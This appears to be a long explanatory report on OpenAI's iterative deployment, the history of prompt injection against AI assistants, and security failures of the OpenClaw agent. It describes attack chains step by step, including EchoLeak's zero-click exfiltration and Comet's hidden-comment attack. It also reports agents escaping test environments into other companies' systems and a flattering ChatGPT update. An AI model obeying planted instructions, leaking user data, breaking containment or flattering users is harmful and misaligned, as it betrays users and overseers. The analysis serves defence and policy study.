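Many language researchers disliked the decision. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, described their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. In posts collected by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of obstructing science, because nobody could reproduce results from a model they did not have. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, supported withholding it and argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

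OpenAI's leaders have since come closer to the critics' view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though one that led to the company's present strategy. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later left OpenAI, had objected when the company made a similar point in March 2025. He wrote on X that GPT-2's release was already gradual, "with lessons shared at each step", according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage feared that OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of danger before it would delay anything.

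Brundage's argument is stronger. A precaution can be reasonable even if the feared harm never happens, and this one did little to hinder research, since researchers could work with the smaller versions from the start. OpenAI also could not have recalled the model once people had downloaded it. With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI could cut off access later because it offered the model only as a hosted service.

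### The argument for releasing in steps

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and asked users for feedback. It calls its general approach iterative deployment. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, and its leaders' later statements, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves gradually, so experience with one model helps people make the next one safe.
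2. Real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss.
3. People, companies and governments adapt better if they meet each new level of ability in turn.
4. The developer uses what it learns to improve its safeguards.
5. The benefits outweigh the harm done along the way.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the central claim at a New York Times event on 18 November 2026. He said that confronting reality was the only way the company knew to make the technology safe, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He described recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents as lessons.

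Twelve days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added a condition by proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check.

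### Are the steps small enough?

Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's models would always be that small.

ChatGPT shows how hard it is to tell in advance which releases will have only a small effect. Developers had been able to use closely related models for months, so the technical advance was modest. But the new product was free and worked like a text conversation, and within two months schools, newspapers and rival companies were rushing to respond.

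OpenAI now proposes to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 does about as well as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. GPT-2 lowered the record on one standard test from 99 to 8.6, and little harm followed. That is only one test, but it suggests that perplexity can fall a lot without models becoming much more dangerous. A small drop may also make them much more dangerous.

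The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, rejects learning as you go for the most powerful systems. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that a company facing a decent chance of extinction should wait until it knows how to avoid it. Nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, so the argument for iterative deployment stops working at some level of ability. This objection doesn't apply to releasing a chatbot like the 2022 ChatGPT, which nobody seriously expected to end the world.

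OpenAI partly accepts this. Its 2025 statement said it might limit some future models to trusted users, and in September 2026 it did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, releasing it in stages to give others time to prepare, as it had with GPT-2 seven years earlier. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, because it was the company's first to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability.

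### Do people have time to adapt?

OpenAI wrote in a February 2023 essay that a gradual transition gives people time to understand AI and "to put regulation in place". European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to their AI Act largely because of ChatGPT. Those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 and several other models, and five days later it replaced ChatGPT's main model with GPT-5.

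Releasing ChatGPT probably led lawmakers to write the rules sooner, since few politicians had paid attention to language models before they could try one. But lawmakers took years to respond to ChatGPT, and OpenAI needed only months to produce its next product. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described considerable concern that AI was moving faster than society could adjust.

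### What public use revealed

Public use has exposed real problems, and companies have fixed some of them within days.

| Problem | When it came to light | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats and declarations of love in long conversations | February 2023 | Limited conversations to five exchanges on 17 February, then gradually relaxed the limit |
| ChatGPT recited memorised text, including contact details, when asked to repeat a word forever | Researchers told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 | Later blocked such requests |
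| After an update, ChatGPT flattered users and praised bad ideas | Late April 2025 | Began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing it |
| Chats that users had shared by link appeared in Google searches | Late July 2025 | Removed the option that allowed this |

Coordinated disclosure has worked for a chatbot. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on requests to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages memorised from its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. But blocking the requests that exposed the passages did not remove them from the model, so another method might still extract them. With ordinary software, a patch would usually remove the flaw.

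The flattery episode supports OpenAI's argument less well. OpenAI said that some of its expert testers had told it before the launch that the updated model felt slightly off. It released the update anyway because its automatic tests and a trial with users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. It also thought the update had relied too much on users' thumbs-up ratings, since people often like being flattered. OpenAI's own testers had therefore noticed something that the trial had not revealed, and feedback from users had helped cause the problem. OpenAI then promised to test for flattery and to give its testers' impressions more weight.

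Using a model reveals problems, but developers need better evidence than the model's popularity to recognise them. Developers can also often learn the same things from a few thousand volunteers as from hundreds of millions of people.

### Early data leaks

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a bug in widely used open-source software:

1. ChatGPT's servers shared a set of connections to a store of user data.
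2. A server asked for one user's data, but something cancelled the request before the answer arrived.
3. The answer stayed on the connection.
4. The server used the same connection for a second user and delivered the first user's data.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and fixed the bug. It later found that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The bug was an ordinary software fault that had little to do with AI, but people were already telling the chatbot things they would not have typed into a search engine.

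Employees also leaked data by using chatbots as intended. Samsung let staff in its chip division use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about three weeks, Korean media reported three cases of employees pasting in confidential material, including source code and a meeting transcript. No outsider is known to have seen the material, but Samsung could not retrieve it from OpenAI's servers. In May, the company banned such tools on its devices.

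Italy's data-protection authority responded fastest. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about whether the company could legally train on personal data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data. That week it also let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. The order led OpenAI to add protections it had not offered in the four months since the launch.

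### What early users gained

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks soon after ChatGPT launched. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% better. Weaker writers gained the most. But the tasks were short and self-contained, and needed little knowledge of a particular company.

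The effects in real jobs look smaller. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The time saved still has value to workers, even if it doesn't raise their pay.

Some benefits depend on safeguards, but early access first gave many pupils an ordinary chatbot without them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils learning mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

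### The pressure on rivals

ChatGPT's success made other companies less cautious. Google had similar chatbots but had kept them from the public, partly because they made things up. In December 2022 its managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 it announced a rival, Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." According to the New York Times, two Google reviewers tried to stop Bard's release because they thought its answers were inaccurate and dangerous, but Google opened it to the public in March anyway.

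This counts against the claim that small releases give everyone time. One company's experiment can lead others to abandon caution and rush their own launches, even though they may learn less that way than from more testing. By late 2025 OpenAI was under this pressure itself, and 9to5Mac describes its GPT-5.2 as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety must determine the company's pace, whatever the business pressure. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. Altman and Brockman wrote that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, which is why they want shared rules.

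### Users as test subjects

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do it. His claim about other industries overlooks software companies, which have sold unfinished products for decades, as Anderson described, but he has a fair point about consent. People in a drug trial learn the risks beforehand, and an independent committee reviews the plan. ChatGPT users saw a warning that its answers might be wrong, and OpenAI used their conversations for training unless they objected.

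People who never use a chatbot have even less say. In October 2026, Altman argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He may be right that the total benefits far outweigh the total harms, but many of the victims will not be the people who benefit.

### What learning by release requires

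A company can learn from its releases only if it hears about failures and tells others who could make the same mistake. OpenAI publicly explained the 2023 leak and the 2025 flattery, but it chose what to disclose and when. In July 2026 it revealed that models in testing had broken out of a closed environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In October Altman promised to disclose more incidents, none as severe (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Yet the Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to the magazine Information Age. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report the most serious incidents within 15 days, but the law does not cover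 most everyday chatbot failures.

The company must also be able to withdraw what it released. It can do this with a hosted service, as in the 2023 shutdown and the 2025 reversal, but not with a model that people have downloaded. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Customers can make it difficult to withdraw even a hosted model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people missed the older model that OpenAI restored it for paying users within days.

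Somebody outside the company should be able to judge the results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral board that would decide who gets early access, so that testers could publish unfavourable findings without fear of losing theirs. No such board existed by late 2026. OpenAI announced in November that researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two independent testing organisations, would assess its models, but OpenAI still decides what to release.

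Finally, the harms must be small enough to put right. Most early chatbot failures met this condition because the software could only produce text, and somebody had to act on it. There were exceptions. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company denies responsibility, but it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It added parental controls in September, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

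David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in 2026 and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Nuclear operators also learn from experience, but they try to learn from near misses. That standard would have been excessive for the ChatGPT of 2022, but it is easier to defend for systems that can break into another company's computers during pre-release testing.

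## AI assistants that obey hidden instructions, 2022 to 2026

From 2023, companies connected chatbots to email, company files and web browsers. These connections turned prompt injection, in which an AI system treats the text it is processing as instructions, from a joke in 2022 into a way to steal data. Nobody knew how to fix the problem when these products went on sale, and there was still no general fix in late 2026.

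### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. A mail assistant typically builds that sequence by joining three things:

1. The developer's standing instructions, such as to help the user with email
2. The user's request, such as a summary of today's messages
3. The messages themselves, including any from strangers

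Developers can put markers between these parts and train the model to give the first two more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model more likely to respect them. The model has no separate category for data, "only ever 'next token'", according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). If a stranger's email contains something that looks like a request, the model may respond as if the user had made it.

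Developers can't solve this by training the model to ignore every request in the text it reads, because users often want it to act on some of those requests. A user who asks an assistant to deal with an email from their landlord wants it to do roughly what the landlord asks. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user would want, which the model often can't tell from the text alone.

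### SQL injection, an older flaw with a cure

Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and a careless programmer builds the command by joining "find the customer called" to whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can add a second command, perhaps one that deletes the customer list, and the database will run it.

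A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it looks like SQL. This works against any text an attacker submits, because the database handles commands and values differently.

SQL injection remained a problem for a long time even though it had a complete fix. David C writes that people first described it in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010. Better default settings made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins.

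### The flaw gets a name, September 2022

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of a trick that worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence that contained a conflicting instruction, and the model followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks.

The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the flaw "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Willison compared it to SQL injection and hoped for a similar fix, with separate inputs for instructions and text. One version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs, but the attack still worked on it. Some people suggested using a second AI to detect attacks, and someone promptly wrote an attack that also addressed the second AI. Willison knew how to beat SQL injection, but wrote four days later, in *I don't know how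 to solve prompt injection* (2022), "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" By April 2023, Willison thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing models.

At that point attackers had little to steal. A recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to talk about overthrowing the president.

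### Attacks through web pages and email, 2023

In these first examples, the attacker typed directly to the AI. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead leave instructions where somebody else's AI would read them, which they named indirect prompt injection. Their main real-world target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. Invisible text on that page could change what the chatbot did.

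The data at risk in Bing Chat was mostly what users could be persuaded to type, such as their names or passwords. Greshake and colleagues expected greater harm from assistants with access to email. An attacker's message could make such an assistant send out private data, or forward the message to everyone in the address book, like a worm. The attacks took little technical skill, and no single fix could stop the whole class of attacks the study described.

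The study also warned that the race to build AI into other products was "not accompanied by adequate guardrails and safety evaluations". Microsoft began selling 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents, to large businesses that November. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had connected it to their work by mid-2024.

### EchoLeak, 2025

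Outsiders found the best-known flaws of the next few years.

| Product | Data at risk | Found by | How fast the maker fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | The user's email | Johann Rehberger, a security researcher | About five months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 (EchoLeak) | Email, files, chats | Aim Security, a start-up | Four to five months |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, 2025 | Gmail messages | Radware, a security company | Under two months |
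| Perplexity's Comet browser, 2025 | Login codes, and potentially any account the user had open | Brave, a rival browser maker | First attempt in two days, still incomplete after four weeks |
| Six AI browser tools, 2026 | Login details | LayerX, a security company | Most makers had not fixed it when the press reported it |

The 2024 Copilot attack began with an email and ended with a link that concealed the stolen data, as *Trust No AI* (2024) describes. The victim still had to click the link. EchoLeak removed that step, and security researchers consider it the first "zero-click" attack on a widely used AI assistant. It worked roughly like this:

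1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that seem to be meant for the employee. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. A second filter should remove outside addresses, but it misses an unusual way of writing them.
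4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. A third safeguard allows only approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service passes the request on, and the information reaches the attacker.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chats and whatever it had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams messages. Ravia (2025) says in Aim's own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, that company administrators had no setting that could have prevented it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

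Aim reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered related problems in May and had repaired the flaw before Aim published its findings on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said this was very slow (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He thought this was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain it to them. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

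Unlike the patches against the worms, this repair reached every customer at once, because Microsoft made it on its own servers and nobody had to install anything. But it blocked only one route by which data could leave Copilot, and the model still had no reliable way to tell an outsider's instructions from an employee's. A similar attack soon worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could search a user's Gmail and visit websites. A hidden instruction in an email could make it send data from the Gmail account to a website. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network.

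### AI browsers, 2025 and 2026

An AI browser contains an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. The agent is useful largely because the user has already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank, but that access also makes it dangerous. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas that October.

Brave's engineers examined Comet while the company was building a similar agent. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib) describes an attack that began with a hidden comment on a Reddit page. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a login code from Perplexity, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply could take over the Perplexity account. Browsers have long prevented one website from reading another's data, but that protection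 didn't help because the agent visited each site as the user.

Perplexity responded within two days, but Brave found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the fix seemed to work, and Brave published a week later. Further tests then showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Coordinated disclosure normally depends on someone being able to tell when a flaw is gone, which is harder when an attacker can reword the attack in endless ways.

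Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, researchers showed that a few words in a Google document could change what its agent did (Fortune, 2025). Willison's biggest complaint about the launch was how little OpenAI had said about prompt injection. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, then addressed it in a long post, which Willison called the most detailed explanation so far (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*).

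In June 2026, LayerX got AI browsers to reveal login details by presenting the task as a game with its own rules. All six tools it tested leaked data, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026). They included Atlas and Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how malicious browser extensions could manipulate agents in five products, including Chrome and Edge. That attack is harder to spread because the victim must have the extension installed.

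### How well the published defences work

Researchers have proposed many defences, and most reported that almost no attacks got through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 of these defences. They suspected the original results looked good because the tests used fixed lists of old attacks, or weak automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

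Their own attacks were adaptive. A program repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand. A few of the 12 defences deal mainly with jailbreaks, but the results below are for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated attacks |
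|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks and blocks them | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and checks whether the agent takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

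Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against the third. On a selection of the tasks, the human contestants between them beat the defence every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The team put no tight limit on computing power and let the attacking program see how suspicious each detector rated every attempt, which a stranger sending emails to a company would not normally know. The tests also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The study is strong evidence that a determined attacker could beat all of these defences, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary criminal would. Nasr and colleagues still recommend using detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors stop some less sophisticated attacks.

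### What a 1% success rate means

A defence that stops 99% of attacks can still be weak, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
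|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are not independent. An assistant that resists an email once will probably resist it again, so repetition achieves less than the table suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a test with 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker reads the defender's earlier answers and changes its approach. Only 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the first turn, which is all that many older tests measure.

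An attacker can also target many people once each. If 100,000 people receive a malicious email and each of their assistants has a 1% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect about 1,000 victims, whether or not the attempts are independent. The company that runs the assistants may notice and block the email before it reaches that many victims, which is an advantage of hosted services.

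### Designs that limit the damage

Since any filter will sometimes fail, many security engineers now assume that an agent will occasionally follow the wrong instructions, and try to limit what it can do when that happens. The Frontier Model Forum recommends watching for the combination called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and the ability to send information out. EchoLeak needed all three. An agent with only two can still make mistakes, but is much harder to use for stealing data.

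Each restriction removes something people want. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent can compare flights but can't check them against the user's private calendar. An agent that reads only messages from known senders can't answer new customers. If an agent can write only to approved addresses, someone has to keep the list up to date.

A more ambitious design, CaMeL, separates the user's request from everything else, much as a parameterised query does. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email:

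1. The system turns the request into a short program: find Anna's email, extract the address, send the report there.
2. It runs the program, and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
3. Before it sends anything, it checks the data against fixed rules. One rule might require the user's approval for any address that came from an email.

Hidden instructions in Anna's email can't add a step, because the program already exists when the system reads the email. They might still change the address, so step 3 matters. These rules are ordinary software and don't depend on a model's judgement, but they make the agent less flexible. It would struggle with a request to do whatever Anna's email asks, because it can't plan the steps before reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules, and strict ones will block some harmless requests.

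David C recommends a simpler rule, that an AI system should have no more access than the person whose text it is reading. An assistant would then lose access to company files while handling a stranger's email. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from using those files to draft a reply, and help with such replies is one of the main reasons to buy it.

Many products instead ask the user to confirm important actions, such as sending an email or buying something. This reduces the product's usefulness less, but it works only if users read the requests. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that users who approve requests without reading them may only appear to provide oversight.

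### Selling a product that may never be fully secure

The NCSC's David C says in a post that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. The post compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. Developers can repair ordinary programs with this flaw, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and therefore advises organisations to reduce the risk. Those that can't tolerate the remaining risk may need to do the job without a language model.

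OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But it argues that a company can keep making attacks harder and more expensive by testing real products and quickly fixing what it finds. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in Atlas. This attacker can try out each attack in a simulation and read the Atlas agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one test, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

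The comparison with scams is fair, since people still use email and banks despite fraud. But people differ in what they fall for, while users of the same product share the same model, so a message that fools one agent will probably fool many others. OpenAI can also update all of its agents at once, whereas a bank can't change how all its customers respond to fraud. The post gives no figures for how often attacks still succeed, so outsiders can't tell how much safer each update makes the product. OpenAI found the resignation attack through its own testing, which it could have done without releasing Atlas to the public.

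The best argument for releasing these assistants despite their flaws may be that the known damage is small. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer, and the other attacks described here were demonstrations by researchers. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, since EchoLeak could hide its source and the Deep Research attack left few traces on the victim's side. Attackers may also have had little reason to try yet. Gruss said in 2025 that most companies were only experimenting with agents. SQL injection attacks peaked more than a decade after the flaw became known, once databases had become a core part of many websites. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as companies build AI into most of their software.

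## OpenClaw: an open-source AI agent adopted in weeks, 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read and send email, browse the web, change files and run commands on the machine, so it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. But many of its problems in early 2026 came from weak passwords, unprotected credentials and unchecked downloads, which security engineers had known how to reduce for years. These problems had little to do with prompt injection.

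### A weekend project

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. The program has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic or Google, then give it access to their accounts. OpenClaw keeps notes between conversations, and users can add abilities by downloading add-ons called skills from a market named ClawHub.

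By the end of January the project had over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it passed 200,000 by late February. Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest rather than use. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of publicly visible installations rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Scans miss privately run copies, which were probably the majority.

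Steinberger called OpenClaw a hobby project and warned, "Most non-techies should not install this." The setup program also displayed a warning, but Cruz believes many people clicked through it, according to *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by the security company Bitsight.

### How private control panels ended up on the internet

Users manage OpenClaw through a web-based control panel. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a code review sympathetic to the project, found that a normal installation accepted connections only from the same computer. However, the supplied configuration for Docker, a tool that runs programs in separate containers, opened the panel to the network. A security company's claim that the panel was open to every network "out of the box", covered in SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations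 and known exploits* (2026), was therefore only partly right.

Many other users opened it themselves. Cruz describes a typical route:

1. The user wants to reach the assistant from anywhere, so they rent a cheap server and tell OpenClaw to accept outside connections.
2. The panel refuses to work over an unencrypted connection. Its error message recommends safer methods, but also names a setting that turns the check off.
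3. The user changes the setting. OpenClaw still demands a password or access token, but accepts one as short as "a".

Other users put a second web server in front of OpenClaw to pass requests along. OpenClaw treated those requests as coming from its own computer, which didn't need a password, so anyone who found the address could get in. Until the end of January, users could also switch off passwords altogether. OpenClaw's users often weakened the protection on purpose because the safe methods took more work, unlike the owners of the cameras that Mirai infected, who had never chosen their factory passwords.

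MITRE (2026), the research organisation, reports that on 25 January a researcher found hundreds of open panels, read the credentials for connected apps and got the agents to run commands. Cruz quotes people who set up a decoy and saw attackers start probing it within minutes, including some who had evidently studied the source code.

### Credentials in plain text

OpenClaw often stored the keys to other services and its notes about the user in unencrypted files, so any program that could read those files could take both. One add-on posed as a weather tool and sent the file of keys to the add-on's author.

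Encrypting the keys would have helped less here than it does in an ordinary password manager, because an agent that works while its owner is asleep must be able to unlock them itself. Malicious software on the same machine may be able to unlock them too. Keys with narrow permissions would have limited the loss whether or not they were encrypted.

### CVE-2026-25253, a takeover in one click

The best-known flaw, which has the catalogue number CVE-2026-25253, also threatened people who had kept their panel private. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by the security company that reported it, describes an attack that takes milliseconds:

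1. Someone who has signed in to their control panel visits a malicious web page.
2. The page opens the panel with a link that names the attacker's server. The panel connects to that server without asking, and sends it the access token.
3. The page uses the victim's browser to connect to OpenClaw on the victim's computer. OpenClaw does not check which website the connection came from.
4. The attacker presents the token, switches off the rule that the user must approve dangerous commands, and runs any command.

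The 2011 technical standard for this type of connection included an instruction for developers to check where connections come from. depthfirst's automated system found the faulty link handling by analysing the public code, and a depthfirst researcher found the missing check. Someone else had independently reported the link-handling bug.

Version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, required confirmation before the panel connected to a new server. depthfirst published the details on 1 February, and the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), followed a day later. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) described further flaws in the Mac version, which had put the panel's password into a web address and left the token where scripts in the browser could read it.

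### An add-on market with hardly any checks

To publish an add-on on the ClawHub market, a person needed a text file and a GitHub account at least one week old. Snyk, a software-security company, points out that the market had no security review and no code signing, which lets users verify who wrote a program. Add-ons ran with all the agent's permissions.

On 26 January researchers demonstrated the danger with their own poisoned add-on, exploiting flaws in the market to make it look popular. It reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. The first known malicious add-on appeared the next day, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious add-ons.

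Most of the malicious add-ons used the same trick, which didn't require a flaw in the software. Users were told in the instructions that the add-on needed another program first, and were given a download link or a command to paste. On a Mac, this installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and cryptocurrency wallets. Some add-ons had names like "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of the market's own tool. Antiy thinks engineers were easy targets because they routinely install extra components to get AI tools working.

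After years of malicious apps, phone makers had learned to check what they distribute. ClawHub opened without those checks, and a mass attack followed within weeks.

### Sorting out the counts

Estimates of how many control panels strangers could reach differ more than sixfold, mainly because the companies counted different things. The largest figure in the table comes from a live dashboard by SecurityScorecard, which published *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*.

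| Exposed installations | Counted by | Date in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys | 31 January | Searched scan results for the panel's two older page titles |
| Over 30,000 | Cruz, for Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Scanned OpenClaw's usual port every day and added up the different installations |
| 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | Matched the panel's icons, security certificates and domain names |
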